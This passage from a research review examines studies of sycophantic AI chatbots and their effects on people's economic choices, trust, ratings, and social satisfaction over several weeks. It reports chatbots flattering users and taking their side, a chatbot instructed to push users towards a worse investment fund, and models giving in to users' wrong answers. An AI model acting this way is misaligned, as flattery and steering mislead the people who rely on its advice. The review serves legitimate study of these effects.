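If the standard deviation without a chat is $1.00, the default chat reduced polarisation by 0.20 standard deviations and the more sycophantic chat reduced it by 0.04. If the two groups are the same size, the average gift is $1.40 in every row, so comparing only averages would show no effect.

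### What happened to choices

Across the real tasks, the gap without a chat was 1.03 standard deviations. The default chat narrowed it by 0.22, or about a fifth (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.28), with both groups moving towards each other by similar amounts. The estimated gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, and the narrowing was statistically significant in ten of them at a lenient 10% threshold. The gap widened significantly in only one task, naming a price for two bags of coffee, and one such result among 30 could easily be due to chance.

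Averaged across the models, the gap after the more sycophantic chat was about the same as with no chat (0.03 narrower, interval from 0.10 narrower to 0.04 wider). Extra sycophancy therefore pushed people towards their first leaning, enough to cancel the effect of the default chat but not to reverse it. The added instruction changed GPT-5.2's effect on the gap by about 0.32 standard deviations, but GPT-4o's by only 0.05.

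The paper's finding of no polarisation applies to participants' choices but not to their confidence. Participants also rated how sure they were that the right choice lay above or below a set point, such as $1.50 in the dictator game. On this measure, the more sycophantic chat pushed the two groups 0.12 standard deviations further apart than no chat did, which is closer to the results on political opinions.

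Conlon and Schwardmann also asked 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields to predict the results. Most (84.7%) correctly expected the default chatbot to be sycophantic, and 82.3% expected a sycophantic chatbot to polarise choices. Only six predicted both that the default chatbot would narrow the gap and that sycophancy would work in the opposite direction.

For this comparison, the researchers used a smaller estimate of the narrowing, 0.13. Three of the tasks offer only two options, and nearly everyone may choose the one they lean towards, so any changes of mind can only bring the groups closer together. The smaller estimate reduces this problem by replacing those choices with ratings of certainty, so it is probably the better measure of how far the chats moved people. The experts predicted the wrong direction, but those who made predictions for individual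 tasks expected only a small effect, averaging 0.08 standard deviations.

### Why a sycophantic chatbot moderated people

Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that the chats contained useful information as well as encouragement, and the information mattered more. One of the objective tasks shows how this could work. A red bag holds 60% red marbles and a blue bag holds 40%. Someone picks a bag, choosing the blue one with twice the probability of the red one, and draws a red marble. The odds on the red bag were 1 to 2 before the draw and are 1.5 to 2 after it, which is a 43% chance.

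A participant who leans towards the red bag has probably thought about the marble and neglected the blue bag's head start. More arguments about the marble would add little, but one mention of the head start could change the participant's answer. A chatbot can therefore give mostly supportive arguments and still move people the other way. Conlon and Schwardmann add that people may discount praise they expect from a chatbot, and that a little validation may make an unwelcome argument easier to accept.

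The conversations fit this explanation. The gap narrowed less when a larger share of the chatbot's arguments supported the user, and that share predicted the effect better than the chatbot's agreeableness or flattery did. In the political experiments, too, one-sided facts changed opinions more than validation did.

The results don't fit two of the other explanations the researchers considered. If obvious flattery had made people suspicious of their own position, the more sycophantic chatbot should have moderated them more, but it moderated them less. Random carelessness after a chat could also have brought the groups together, but it should have made people less accurate on the objective tasks, and they became more accurate.

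The extra thinking time is harder to rule out. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that the content of the chats mattered, and that the gap did not narrow more in tasks where people took longer. Time is therefore not the whole explanation. But the experiment had no group that spent the three minutes thinking alone, so reflection could still have made people more moderate while sycophancy made them less so.

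### Whether people decided better

In the objective tasks, errors were 0.12 standard deviations smaller after the default chat than with no chat, a modest improvement but the best evidence that the advice helped. After the more sycophantic chat, errors were 0.10 standard deviations smaller in the simplest analysis. When the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks, this fell to 0.04 and was no longer significant.

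In the subjective tasks, moving away from a first leaning may not be an improvement. Someone who meant to send the stranger $2.50 but sends $1.80 after a chat may have thought of something important, or may have been talked out of a generous act they would have been happy with. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that people became more certain, by 0.12 standard deviations, that they had made the best decision for themselves. But the more sycophantic chatbot raised certainty by 0.19 standard deviations while giving more one-sided arguments, so a rise in certainty is poor evidence that people learned something useful.

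AI advice can also change people's decisions substantially without improving them. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 400 South Korean employees divide a hypothetical pension among eleven products, with a bonus that depended on performance. Each then saw one of two fixed AI recommendations, one cautious and one aggressive, and could revise their choice. Most (81%) did, and those who moved towards the recommendation typically went about halfway. About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried through to the final portfolios. The recommendation people saw changed how much risk they took, but had no detectable effect on their expected return for a given amount of risk.

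The recommendations were the same whatever the person had first chosen, so they were not sycophantic, and there was no group without AI advice. But the experiment shows a weakness in using polarisation to judge advice, because people who started far apart end up closer together if everyone moves towards the same recommendation, whether it is good or bad. AI recommendations may be bad, since Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann (2025), in *Biased echoes*, found that investment advice from language models increased several kinds of portfolio risk, including trend chasing and concentration in particular countries and industries.

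An average improvement can also hide harm to people who start out wrong. Suppose 60 people lean the right way and 40 lean the wrong way. A chat cuts the first group's average error from 10 to 6 but raises the second group's from 30 to 34. The overall average falls from 18 to 17.2, even though the group that needed correcting ended up further off. Conlon and Schwardmann do not report separate results for people who first leaned the right way and those who leaned the wrong way. In the objective tasks, the default chat narrowed the gap by 0.18 standard deviations, so it probably did not entrench most mistaken users. This is less clear for the more sycophantic chat, which barely narrowed the gap in those tasks. The closest breakdown they report is for people who at first misunderstood the instructions. The default chat moderated them more than others (0.36 against 0.19), although that difference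 could be due to chance.

In *Breaking Bad Financial Habits*, Ross, So and Lo (2026) studied people who held common misconceptions about money. Some discussed a misconception with a chatbot that had no instruction to correct it, some wrote out their own reasons for believing it, and a control group did an unrelated task. On average, the chatbot discussion changed belief no more than the unrelated task did, but this average hid harm to some participants. In the chatbot group, 27.6% became noticeably surer of the misconception, compared with 10.8% of the control group. About half of that increase also appeared among people who only wrote out their reasons, so putting the belief into words probably accounts for part of it. A chatbot instructed to correct the misconception weakened belief by 49 points on a 200-point scale.

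These were beliefs rather than paid choices, but they show why the missing breakdown matters. An experiment under way at MIT, which LaMontagne describes in *AI Sycophancy*, may help provide one. The researchers plan to vary a model's tone separately from whether it shifts its factual answers towards the user's beliefs, and to measure how good people's decisions are.

Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks, such as dividing $3 with a stranger or thinking about the price of coffee, also involve little personal history and have little bearing on people's self-respect. The researchers accept that sycophancy may do more harm where identity or ego is involved.

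According to the paper's abstract, the chats moderated people in both moral and non-moral tasks, but the evidence from the moral tasks the study included is uncertain. The estimate for moral tasks alone is a narrowing of 0.07, with an interval from 0.21 narrower to 0.07 wider. That estimate is not significantly different from the result for other tasks, but it is also not significantly different from zero.

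The more sycophantic chatbot did not make people detectably less generous in these tasks. The "up" option was usually the more generous one, such as sending money or cooperating. People who leaned towards "up" moved 0.14 standard deviations further in that direction after the chat, while those who leaned the other way did not become significantly less generous.

### Giving to charity and choosing a fund

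In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) also compared AI advice with no advice. About 420 people talked to GPT-5.5, another participant or nobody, then decided how to split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. The model affirmed the person's plan in 87% of chats, compared with 47% for human advisers. These advisers are a better comparison for the model than Reddit comments, because both held live conversations about the same decision.

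Average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice. None of the differences in donations or confidence was statistically significant. But the figures imply that the true effect of AI advice on donations, compared with no advice, could plausibly be anywhere from about £10 less to £1 more, so the study cannot rule out that the AI cut donations by a third.

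Maier and colleagues also could not tell whether AI advice polarised donations. They asked for a first preference only in the two advice groups, so they had no way to compare the gap in donations there with the gap among people who got no advice.

One result did suggest that the model adapted to its users. When the researchers asked it directly how to divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. When it suggested an amount in conversation, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90.

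People follow bad advice even when money is at stake. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) had people choose between two funds that tracked the same index but charged different fees. Suppose fund A takes £1 from each payment and 5% at the end, while fund B takes £4 and 1%. Before any growth, a £40 payment leaves £37.05 in A and £35.64 in B, while a £100 payment leaves £94.05 in A and £95.04 in B. The better fund therefore depends on the size of the payment, not on how the market performs.

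The researchers instructed a chatbot to promote one of the funds, chosen at random. Compared with no advice, the share of people who picked the better fund rose by 23.6 percentage points when the chatbot promoted that fund and fell by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. A University of Bayreuth press release (2026) breaks down results by amount invested. Among those investing larger amounts, more than 87% chose correctly without advice, but fewer than half did after misleading AI advice. Among those investing smaller amounts, good advice raised the share who chose correctly from about 28% to more than 74%.

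This experiment tested deliberate steering, because the chatbot promoted its fund whatever the user preferred. A sycophantic assistant would instead back the fund the user already favoured. About 72% of the smaller investors chose the worse fund on their own, so an assistant that argued only for their first choice would have confirmed a mistake for most of them. The default chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, by contrast, usually raised arguments on both sides.

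### Whether assistants will become more sycophantic

The moderating effect might not last if the default chatbot was unusually restrained or if companies are making their products more sycophantic. To check, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the experiment's opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. All raised more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. About 65% were less sycophantic than the default chatbot, and none was as sycophantic as the version instructed to reassure people. The researchers found no significant upward trend in sycophancy since 2024.

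The comparison covers only first replies, so it would miss sycophancy that appears later in a conversation. It also concerns economic decisions, and a model that gives balanced advice about savings accounts may still side with the user in a family quarrel.

Participants did not prefer the more sycophantic chatbot either. After each chat, they rated how useful and enjoyable the chatbot was from 1 to 5 and said whether they wanted the same one or a different one for a later task. For 1% of participants, one of these choices determined which chatbot they got. They rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable than the default one. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, a difference significant only at the 10% level. The choice of model mattered more, as GPT-5.2 was about five percentage points more popular than GPT-4o.

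These differences are tiny, and they do not show that people dislike sycophancy, because the default chatbot was already sycophantic and there was no neutral one to compare it with. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already have found roughly the level of sycophancy users like. Participants also rated the chatbot without learning whether it had led them to a good decision. Caprini and colleagues have registered a trial in which half the participants will learn the correct answer before they rate the AI's response, which should show how much people value agreement once they know it was wrong.

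Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether people seek advice mainly where it does most harm by asking participants, before each decision, whether they would rather chat about the current task or a later one. Participants wanted help more often with objective and complex tasks than with moral and strategic ones. The default chat narrowed the gap by 0.20 standard deviations whether or not they had wanted it. It also moderated people who used AI at least weekly more than it moderated others (0.26 against 0.10), so regular users were not the most easily pushed towards their first leaning in these tasks.

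## Ratings, trust and choice between assistants

In Coelho and Hale's international survey of what people want from AI, truthfulness came up more often than any other value, according to *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. Yet in the experiments on quarrels and politics, people preferred chatbots that took their side, but people making paid decisions liked the more sycophantic of two chatbots very slightly less. These findings differ partly because researchers count different things as a preference.

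Suppose an assistant tells someone that their angry resignation email is brave and fair. They may rate the assistant highly after that one chat, but they have nothing to compare it with. If they also tried an assistant that asked whether they had another job lined up, they could choose between the two side by side, although they would lose nothing by choosing badly. If the choice had stakes, they could lose something, such as money or the use of a better assistant in a later task. Whether they come back the next week can reflect how the resignation turned out, but also habit.

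### Ratings after one chat

Most of the evidence consists of ratings. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* describes an experiment in which 200 people each discussed three issues with one of four assistants: stronger moderation of social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. The assistants all ran on GPT-5.4-mini and differed only in their hidden instructions.

The objective assistant was told to judge claims on their merits, correct mistakes directly and change its position only for a good reason. It could agree or disagree with users, whereas a neutral assistant could not disagree and a challenging one was not free to agree. The default assistant had no such instructions. A mildly sycophantic assistant could raise concerns, but only gently and after affirming what was reasonable in the user's view. A strongly sycophantic one had to agree even when in doubt and could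 never tell users they were wrong.

Participants gave the objective assistant the lowest ratings. On five-point scales, it scored 0.78 points below the default assistant for respect, 0.64 below for satisfaction and 0.52 below for trust, after statistical adjustment. It also scored between 0.47 and 0.81 points below the two sycophantic assistants for respect and satisfaction. Neither sycophantic assistant's ratings differed significantly from the default assistant's.

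One explanation is that the default model was already sycophantic. On three sets of two-choice test questions, it gave the answer that matched the user's stated view 72% to 80% of the time, compared with 50% for an even-handed model. But the experiment had only about 50 people per assistant, so it could easily have missed a quarter-point difference between the default and sycophantic assistants.

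The low ratings for the objective assistant may also have had little to do with disagreement. It was instructed to be brief, skip unnecessary praise and not soften its corrections too much, whereas the sycophantic assistants were instructed to be warm. An assistant that corrected people kindly might have been rated as highly as the default one. The paper acknowledges that the experiment cannot separate the effect of agreement from the effect of manner.

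The paper's title also needs careful reading, because the researchers measured accuracy and approval in different conversations. For accuracy, a simulated user repeatedly pressed each assistant to accept a wrong answer to a factual question. The objective assistant ended up with the right answer 82% of the time, the default one 60% and the strongly sycophantic one 9%. On neutral questions, all four were about equally accurate. Participants never saw these tests, and the issues they discussed had no agreed right answer, so their ratings do not show that they would knowingly accept less accuracy for a more pleasant assistant.

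Lee (2026), in the Korean-language article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, describes a similar result from an experiment by Hall and Hart, published in *Computers in Human Behavior*. Each of 438 people picked a romantic or relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with a sycophantic chatbot, a challenging one or a popular model in its default state. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot found it more appealing, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again than those who used the challenging one. Appeal and enjoyment were about the same for the default chatbot as for the sycophantic one.

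This suggests that a company would displease its users by making its chatbot argue, but not that it would please them by making the chatbot more agreeable. The trust ratings in Cheng and colleagues' experiments and the enjoyment ratings in Rathje and colleagues' suggest the same.

### Agreement with and without praise

In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2026) had 224 American adults discuss driverless cars with a chatbot running on GPT-4o, and varied the chatbot's agreement and praise separately. They chose driverless cars because an earlier sample was almost evenly split on them, with 45% positive and 40% negative.

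Every version of the chatbot opened with a balanced overview and then asked for the participant's opinion. Two versions then took the participant's side, so a sceptic heard only about risks and a supporter only about benefits. The other two kept presenting both sides. Within each pair, one version praised the participant, with phrases such as "That's an excellent point!", and the other used a professional tone without praise.

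Afterwards, participants rated how artificial and insincere the chatbot seemed, and whether it was pretending in order to please. Sun and Wang reversed these ratings to get an authenticity score from 1 to 7.

| What the chatbot did | With praise | In a neutral tone |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the user's side | 3.55 | 4.09 |
| Kept giving both sides | 4.03 | 3.71 |

Agreement made the chatbot seem more authentic when its tone was neutral, but less authentic when combined with praise. Sun and Wang suggest that people take a single friendly signal at face value but question the chatbot's motives when they see several together.

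When nothing else about a chatbot seems designed to please, its agreement looks like a sincere judgement of the argument. One man who got agreement without praise, for example, did not think the chatbot was programmed to agree, and credited his own "good points about the future of driverless cars". Among those who got both agreement and praise, 26 expressed scepticism, and one compared the chatbot to a "yes man" whom nobody takes seriously. Praise did less damage when the chatbot kept giving both sides, perhaps because this showed that it was not saying only what the user wanted to hear.

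The effect on trust is less direct. Participants who found the chatbot more authentic also trusted it more, and from this Sun and Wang estimate that agreement raises trust when the tone is neutral and lowers it when the chatbot also gives praise. People whose chatbot agreed with them were also less irritated and less inclined to look for flaws in its replies, and people who reacted this way tended to rate it as more reliable and expert. Praise gave people more of a sense of human contact (4.10 against 3.56 on a seven-point scale), which also went with higher trust. When a chatbot both agrees and flatters, the estimated effect through authenticity lowers trust while these other effects raise it, so the experiment does not establish that people trusted it less overall. Participants also rated authenticity and trust in the same survey, so someone who liked the chatbot may have scored it higher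 on both.

The result is not statistically strong either. The evidence that praise changed the effect of agreement was only just significant (p = 0.033). Going by the standard errors, neither the 0.48-point difference in the praise column nor the 0.38-point difference in the neutral column would be significant by itself. The praise also hardly registered with participants, who rated the praising versions only slightly higher than the neutral ones for qualities such as warmth and friendliness (4.97 versus 4.81).

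But Cheng and colleagues found a similar pattern in one of their experiments with written conflicts, where siding with the user hardly raised moral trust if the tone was warm. Both results are borderline, but together they are more convincing than either alone. If the effect is real, a developer who removes a chatbot's gushing compliments but leaves its agreement alone may make that agreement more credible.

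### Choosing one of three

A rating cannot show which assistant someone would choose after trying several. To test that choice, Ibrahim and colleagues asked 500 American adults to each describe a personal situation on which they wanted advice. Participants then had three exchanges with each of three assistants, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. They saw the assistants in random order, labelled only as models A, B and C. They then chose the one they most wanted to keep talking to.

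Of the three assistants, 54.6% of people chose the sycophantic one (95% confidence interval about 50% to 59%), compared with the 33% expected by chance. Roughly 25% and 20% chose the other two. The preference held across topics and did not depend on which assistant people had tried first. It also fits older research on selective exposure.

People who chose the sycophantic assistant were more likely than the others to say it understood them best, and more likely than those who chose the challenging assistant to say it was the easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging assistant were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

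In Ibrahim and colleagues' comparison, the share of people who said their assistant gave the most useful advice did not differ significantly between the three groups, so usefulness does not explain why one group chose differently from another. They draw a slightly broader conclusion, that people did not choose the sycophantic assistant for the quality of its advice. Some people who picked it may still have thought its advice the best.

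In another of their experiments, 391 people discussed a personal situation with either the sycophantic or the neutral assistant. The sycophantic one scored higher for understanding and care (d = 0.54) and for giving people confidence and clarity about what to do next (d = 0.39). For practical advice and new perspectives, the difference was close to zero (d = 0.07) and not significant.

Participants could form a first impression in three exchanges, but they could hardly find out whether the advice worked. The neutral and challenging assistants were also unlike most products, and someone choosing between a strongly sycophantic assistant and an ordinary one might have less reason to prefer the sycophantic one.

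That is closer to the choice Conlon and Schwardmann offered. Their participants' choice could determine which chatbot they got for a later task, so it is the nearest any of these experiments comes to a paid choice. Participants showed no preference for extra sycophancy. The stakes might explain the difference from the three-way choice, but so might the alternative on offer or the subject. People thinking about savings accounts may have less need to feel understood than people worrying about a friendship. An experiment that offered the same assistants with and without stakes could separate these explanations. Unlike subscribers, no participant in any of these experiments had to pay for the assistant they preferred.

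### Whether people go on using it

In an early experiment, people trusted a sycophantic model less than a standard one. In *Flattering to Deceive* (Carro, 2024), 100 people answered three factual questions, such as the month Napoleon died. Half used standard ChatGPT and half used a version instructed to agree with them. Participants gave a first answer and then a final one to each question. They had to consult the chatbot on the first question but could ignore it on the other two.

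Of the 50 people with standard ChatGPT, 47 (94%) used it and followed its answer on all three questions, compared with 29 of the 50 (58%) with the sycophantic version. Self-reported trust rose among people with the standard version and fell among those with the sycophantic one, although by less than one point on a five-point scale.

Half the participants in each group learned the correct answer after each question. In the sycophantic group, the fall in trust was statistically significant only among these people. Similarly, Jones and colleagues found that students discounted an unreliable assistant only if they learned the right answers. Yet of the 16 people in Carro's sycophantic group who followed the chatbot throughout without ever learning the answers, 15 said that its responses were neither reliable nor accurate, and 12 said this was because it tended to agree with them.

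These 16 show why continued use is a poor measure of trust. They also show a problem with the experiment, because "following" a chatbot that repeats your answer just means keeping that answer. Someone who ignored the chatbot and trusted their own first guess could give the same final answer and count as distrusting it.

The sycophancy was also blatant, as Carro acknowledges. The study excluded 70 people because they had not followed the instructions or because the sycophantic version had malfunctioned and given accurate answers instead of agreeing. Those who remained had seen it agree as intended, and many regarded its behaviour as abnormal. In the sycophantic group, 38% said they would go on using language models under different conditions, such as with standard ChatGPT.

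The subject of a conversation may affect how users judge an assistant as much as the degree of sycophancy does. Someone who asks when Napoleon died wants a date, and an assistant that repeats their guess has plainly failed. But a user asking about a difficult friendship may want to feel understood as well as to get advice, and an agreeable assistant at least makes them feel understood.

Two optional questions within half an hour are very different from continued use in ordinary life. Companies can observe continued use, but favourable short-term signals may mislead them. OpenAI acknowledged this about the update it withdrew in 2025, which Sun and Wang cite as an example of optimising for short-term satisfaction.

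### Whether the preferred assistant helped

Hall and Hart's participants preferred the sycophantic chatbot, but those who used the challenging one felt they had learned more. According to Lee, they also wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more depth. Here too, the default chatbot resembled the sycophantic one. Hall and Hart interpret the longer replies as a sign of cognitive engagement, the effort people put into thinking a problem through.

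Hall and Hart's result is good evidence that the chatbot people liked less made them work harder, but weaker evidence that the work helped them. People can feel they have learned something when they haven't, and they may write more simply because a chatbot that disputes their view makes them defend it. Defending a mistaken view could even entrench it. In the study of financial misconceptions by Ross and colleagues, some people became more confident in a false belief after only writing out their reasons for it.

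In the experiments on quarrels and politics, sycophantic chatbots also made people less willing to make amends or raised their opinion of themselves. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* found much smaller differences in outcomes. In addition to the 200 people who discussed public issues, 198 others each wrote two emails, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbours. They drafted each email alone, got at least two rounds of feedback from one of the same four assistants and revised it themselves. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored the drafts from 0 to 5 without being told which assistant had helped or whether a draft was the first or the last.

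| Assistant | Discussions after which opinion was stronger | Discussions after which confidence was lower | Average gain in email score | Average words added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 19.0% | 13.9% | 0.34 | 14.7 |
| Default | 28.3% | 3.6% | 0.29 | 8.9 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 28.0% | 7.0% | 0.32 | 6.7 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 26.4% | 9.7% | 0.24 | 8.8 |

People changed their opinion rating in about 37% of discussions, and their confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale. Neither result differed significantly between assistants. The odds of confidence falling were about five times as high with the objective assistant as with the default one (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 13.6), but the overall test for differences between the four assistants narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple outcomes. The table also shows that confidence fell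 more often with the strongly sycophantic assistant than with the default one, so falls in confidence did not consistently become less common as sycophancy increased. A loss of confidence about a four-day week is not clearly good or bad for anyone.

The emails are more informative, because users benefit from better writing. Emails improved whichever assistant people used, and the final scores did not differ significantly between assistants after adjustment for first-draft quality. People who got feedback from the objective assistant added about eight more words than those who used the mildly sycophantic one, but their emails were not detectably better.

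Sycophantic feedback may still be harmful. The confidence intervals for the differences in final score run from about 0.1 points below the default assistant to about 0.2 above it. Although that range is narrow for a five-point scale, it is wide compared with the average gain of 0.3 points. The study also had no group that revised without feedback, so much of the gain may have come from rereading the email. Complaints about headphones and noise are fairly easy to write, so an overly kind assistant had few serious faults to overlook. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, students had to find errors they did not understand, and their programs ended up far worse with sycophantic help than with corrective help.

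The evidence shows a conflict between approval and benefit for some outcomes but not for others. People liked a sycophantic assistant more than a challenging one, but they reported learning less with it and seemed to judge themselves less accurately. They also liked the default assistant more than the objective one, and the researchers did not detect worse results in average confidence or email quality. Feeling understood is also a benefit in itself, which studies that measure only harm will miss.

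None of these experiments measured how people fared with an assistant they had chosen themselves. The three-way choice experiment ended once people had chosen, and Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned people to assistants in their three-week study. People who would choose a sycophantic assistant might suffer more than average from using it if they are the ones who most need a second opinion, or they might suffer less if they mainly want company and get their advice elsewhere.

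It is also unclear how much agreement people prefer, because most of these experiments compare two or three fixed styles and the best-liked level could lie between them. The experiment under way at the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy may help answer this, since it tests how people respond to different levels of sycophancy.

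## Experiments lasting several weeks

Nearly all the AI experiments described so far ended within an hour or so. Over weeks of use, people might learn to discount an assistant's agreement, or the effects of that agreement might build up. Ibrahim and colleagues ran what they describe as the first long-term experiment on sycophantic AI, a three-week trial in which people discussed personal problems with the same assistant. Other teams have run trials of similar length that varied something other than sycophancy, such as how friendly the assistant was.

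### What people want from friends and from AI

Ibrahim and colleagues first ran three shorter studies. In one, 228 American adults described a situation they wanted advice on. Some then rated how important it would be to get various kinds of support from someone close to them, and others did the same for an AI chatbot. People wanted understanding and care (d = 0.77) and validation (d = 0.64) much more from someone close to them than from a chatbot. They wanted confidence about what to do next somewhat more from someone close to them (d = 0.29), and practical advice about equally from both.

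In the comparison of 391 people's ratings described in the previous section, a sycophantic assistant outdid a neutral one mainly on care and validation, kinds of support that people look to friends for and don't especially expect from a chatbot.

In the last of the three, 592 people named the friend, relative or partner they would normally ask for advice, then discussed their situation with a sycophantic or a neutral assistant. Afterwards they predicted how a conversation with that person would go. Those who had used the sycophantic assistant expected to need slightly more effort to be understood (d = 0.18, p = 0.03). They were also more inclined to feel that they had already talked about the situation enough (d = 0.26).

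None of the participants went on to have the conversation, so the study cannot show whether being understood would have taken more effort, or whether they would have skipped the conversation. The words "more effortful" in the paper's title refer to this prediction, which participants made after a single chat, and not to anything Ibrahim and colleagues observed over three weeks.

### Twelve conversations in three weeks

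For the long trial, Ibrahim and colleagues recruited a sample of American adults that matched the national population on age, gender and ethnicity, and analysed data from 1,364 of them. They randomly assigned each person to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to a no-AI control. People with an assistant had four conversations a week, each on a topic they picked from a list of 16. The assistant had no memory of earlier conversations. About 84% of these participants completed all 12 conversations, and dropout did not differ significantly between conditions.

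The researchers named four main outcomes in advance: whether participants would rather take a personal problem to the AI or to someone close to them, how understood they felt by other people, how intellectually humble they were, and how they rated themselves against the average person. The researchers also listed satisfaction with social interactions in advance, but only as an exploratory measure.

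| Outcome | Sycophantic compared with neutral (d) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for close others over the AI as a source of advice | 0.19 weaker | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | 0.20 lower | Yes |
| Time spent with other people | 0.03 lower | No |
| Feeling understood by other people | 0.08 lower | No |
| Intellectual humility | 0.01 higher | No |
| Self-rating against the average person | 0.06 higher | No |
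| Self-rating against people they know | 0.11 higher | No (p = 0.08) |

Participants still preferred friends and family for advice, but the sycophantic assistant reduced that preference by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. The reduction appeared early and lasted all three weeks, so most of it did not depend on prolonged use.

Average satisfaction with social interactions was 5.51 out of 7 in the sycophantic condition and 5.70 in the neutral one. A randomly chosen person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than one from the sycophantic group about 56% of the time. The researchers corrected for comparing the sycophantic condition with more than one other condition, but not for the number of outcomes they measured. Because the difference is small and the analysis was exploratory, the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

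Only one of the four main outcomes changed detectably. Humility did not, although earlier psychology gave some reasons to expect that validation would make people humbler and others to expect that it would close their minds. If the four groups were about equal in size, the true effect on humility is unlikely to be larger than about 0.15 in either direction. The result for feeling understood by other people is less conclusive, because the data are compatible with a fall as large as the one in satisfaction.

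Participants did not come to see themselves as better than average either. In the political experiments by Rathje and colleagues, by contrast, people rated themselves more highly after a brief chat with a sycophantic bot. The boost may be short-lived, or may depend on the topic or the comparison condition.

People felt better after talking to the sycophantic assistant than after talking to the neutral or challenging one, but the three groups did not differ in emotional well-being. People in the sycophantic group were more certain of their views than those in the challenging group, but not more certain than those in the neutral group. This suggests that some of the confidence gap in experiments without a neutral condition comes from the challenging assistant making people doubt themselves.

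Over the three weeks, people did report feeling increasingly understood by the sycophantic assistant, and to a lesser extent by the neutral one, even though neither could remember them.

### Why satisfaction might have fallen

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that an assistant that effortlessly understands users makes their friends seem worse by comparison. People who used the neutral assistant felt 0.56 points more understood by other people than by the AI. With the sycophantic assistant, the gap was only 0.13 points. The researchers' separate study of 1,099 people discussing conflicts makes a worse opinion of particular people seem a less likely explanation.

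To test their explanation, they used mediation analysis, which separates the part of a treatment's effect that occurs through an intermediate variable from the rest. The narrower gap accounted for 0.079 points of the difference in satisfaction, or 41%. The remaining 59% was not statistically significant but could still be a real effect.

A more basic limit of the analysis is that the researchers randomly assigned people to assistants but could not randomly assign how understood they felt. Someone who spent the week arguing with their sister will probably feel misunderstood and be dissatisfied with their social life, whatever their chatbot said. Mediation analysis treats the dissatisfaction as an effect of feeling misunderstood unless researchers have measured and adjusted for everything else that could link the two.

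The gap is also hard to interpret because it combines a rating of people with a rating of the AI. Suppose the sycophantic assistant makes people feel more understood by the AI without changing how they feel about their friends. The gap would still narrow, and people with a small gap would still tend to be less satisfied with their social lives, because many of them have unsympathetic friends. Mediation analysis would then attribute part of any fall in satisfaction to the narrower gap, even though comparing friends with the AI had no effect on satisfaction.

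The results are compatible with this possibility. Feeling understood by the AI did not by itself explain the drop in satisfaction, and feeling understood by other people did not change significantly. The drop in satisfaction rests on random assignment, so it is better supported than the idea that AI raises people's standards for their friends, though that idea may be right.

The same caution applies to the shift in where people would seek advice. Separate analyses attributed 59% of it to feeling understood by the AI, 48% to finding the conversations helpful and 34% to feeling good afterwards. These add up to more than 100% because the three factors overlap, so the shares cannot show how much each one contributed.

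### The missing comparison with no AI

The paper compares the sycophantic assistant with the neutral and challenging ones, but its main text does not report how any of the three compared with the no-AI control. The 0.19-point difference in satisfaction therefore has at least two possible explanations. Sycophantic AI may have made people less satisfied than they would have been without it, or talking through a problem with a neutral assistant may have improved their dealings with other people while the sycophantic assistant had no effect.

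The control group might not have settled the matter anyway. Unlike participants in the other groups, its members did not rate their advice preferences and social lives during the three weeks. They could not have rated their preference for an assigned chatbot either, since they didn't have one.

### An assistant that tries to be a friend

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how much an assistant tried to form a relationship with the user. A relationship-seeking assistant joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences of its own and showed a personal interest in the user. A relationship-avoiding one was cold and formal. The researchers controlled this behaviour with a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to a language model's internal calculations to push its replies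 in a particular direction. They multiplied the vector by −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 to produce five versions of the assistant.

In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to one version of the assistant for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed personal and emotional topics and half discussed government policy. People with a relationship-seeking assistant rated it 7.4 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than people with a relationship-avoiding one, but no more helpful.

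The relationship-seeking versions' lead in engagement ratings shrank with use, from 11 points in the first conversation to 4 by the twentieth. Their ratings fell, while those of the cold versions rose. A company that tested these assistants in single conversations, as most of the experiments on approval do, would overestimate how much people would like the friendlier ones a month later.

People most liked the moderately relationship-seeking version, set at 0.5, and gave lower ratings to the version set at 1. They may likewise prefer a moderate amount of agreement.

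Attachment followed a different course from liking, growing over the month in every condition. Each week, participants rated how sad they were that their conversations were over. Their sadness was 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions and grew slightly faster with them. Most of the growth came in the last week, when people were about to lose the assistant. The relationship-seeking versions also raised people's intention to seek AI companionship by 5.8 points. In a second study, 1,506 people had just one session, and a month later their intentions did not differ significantly between the versions. Repeated contact may therefore be necessary for this effect, although the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two studies.

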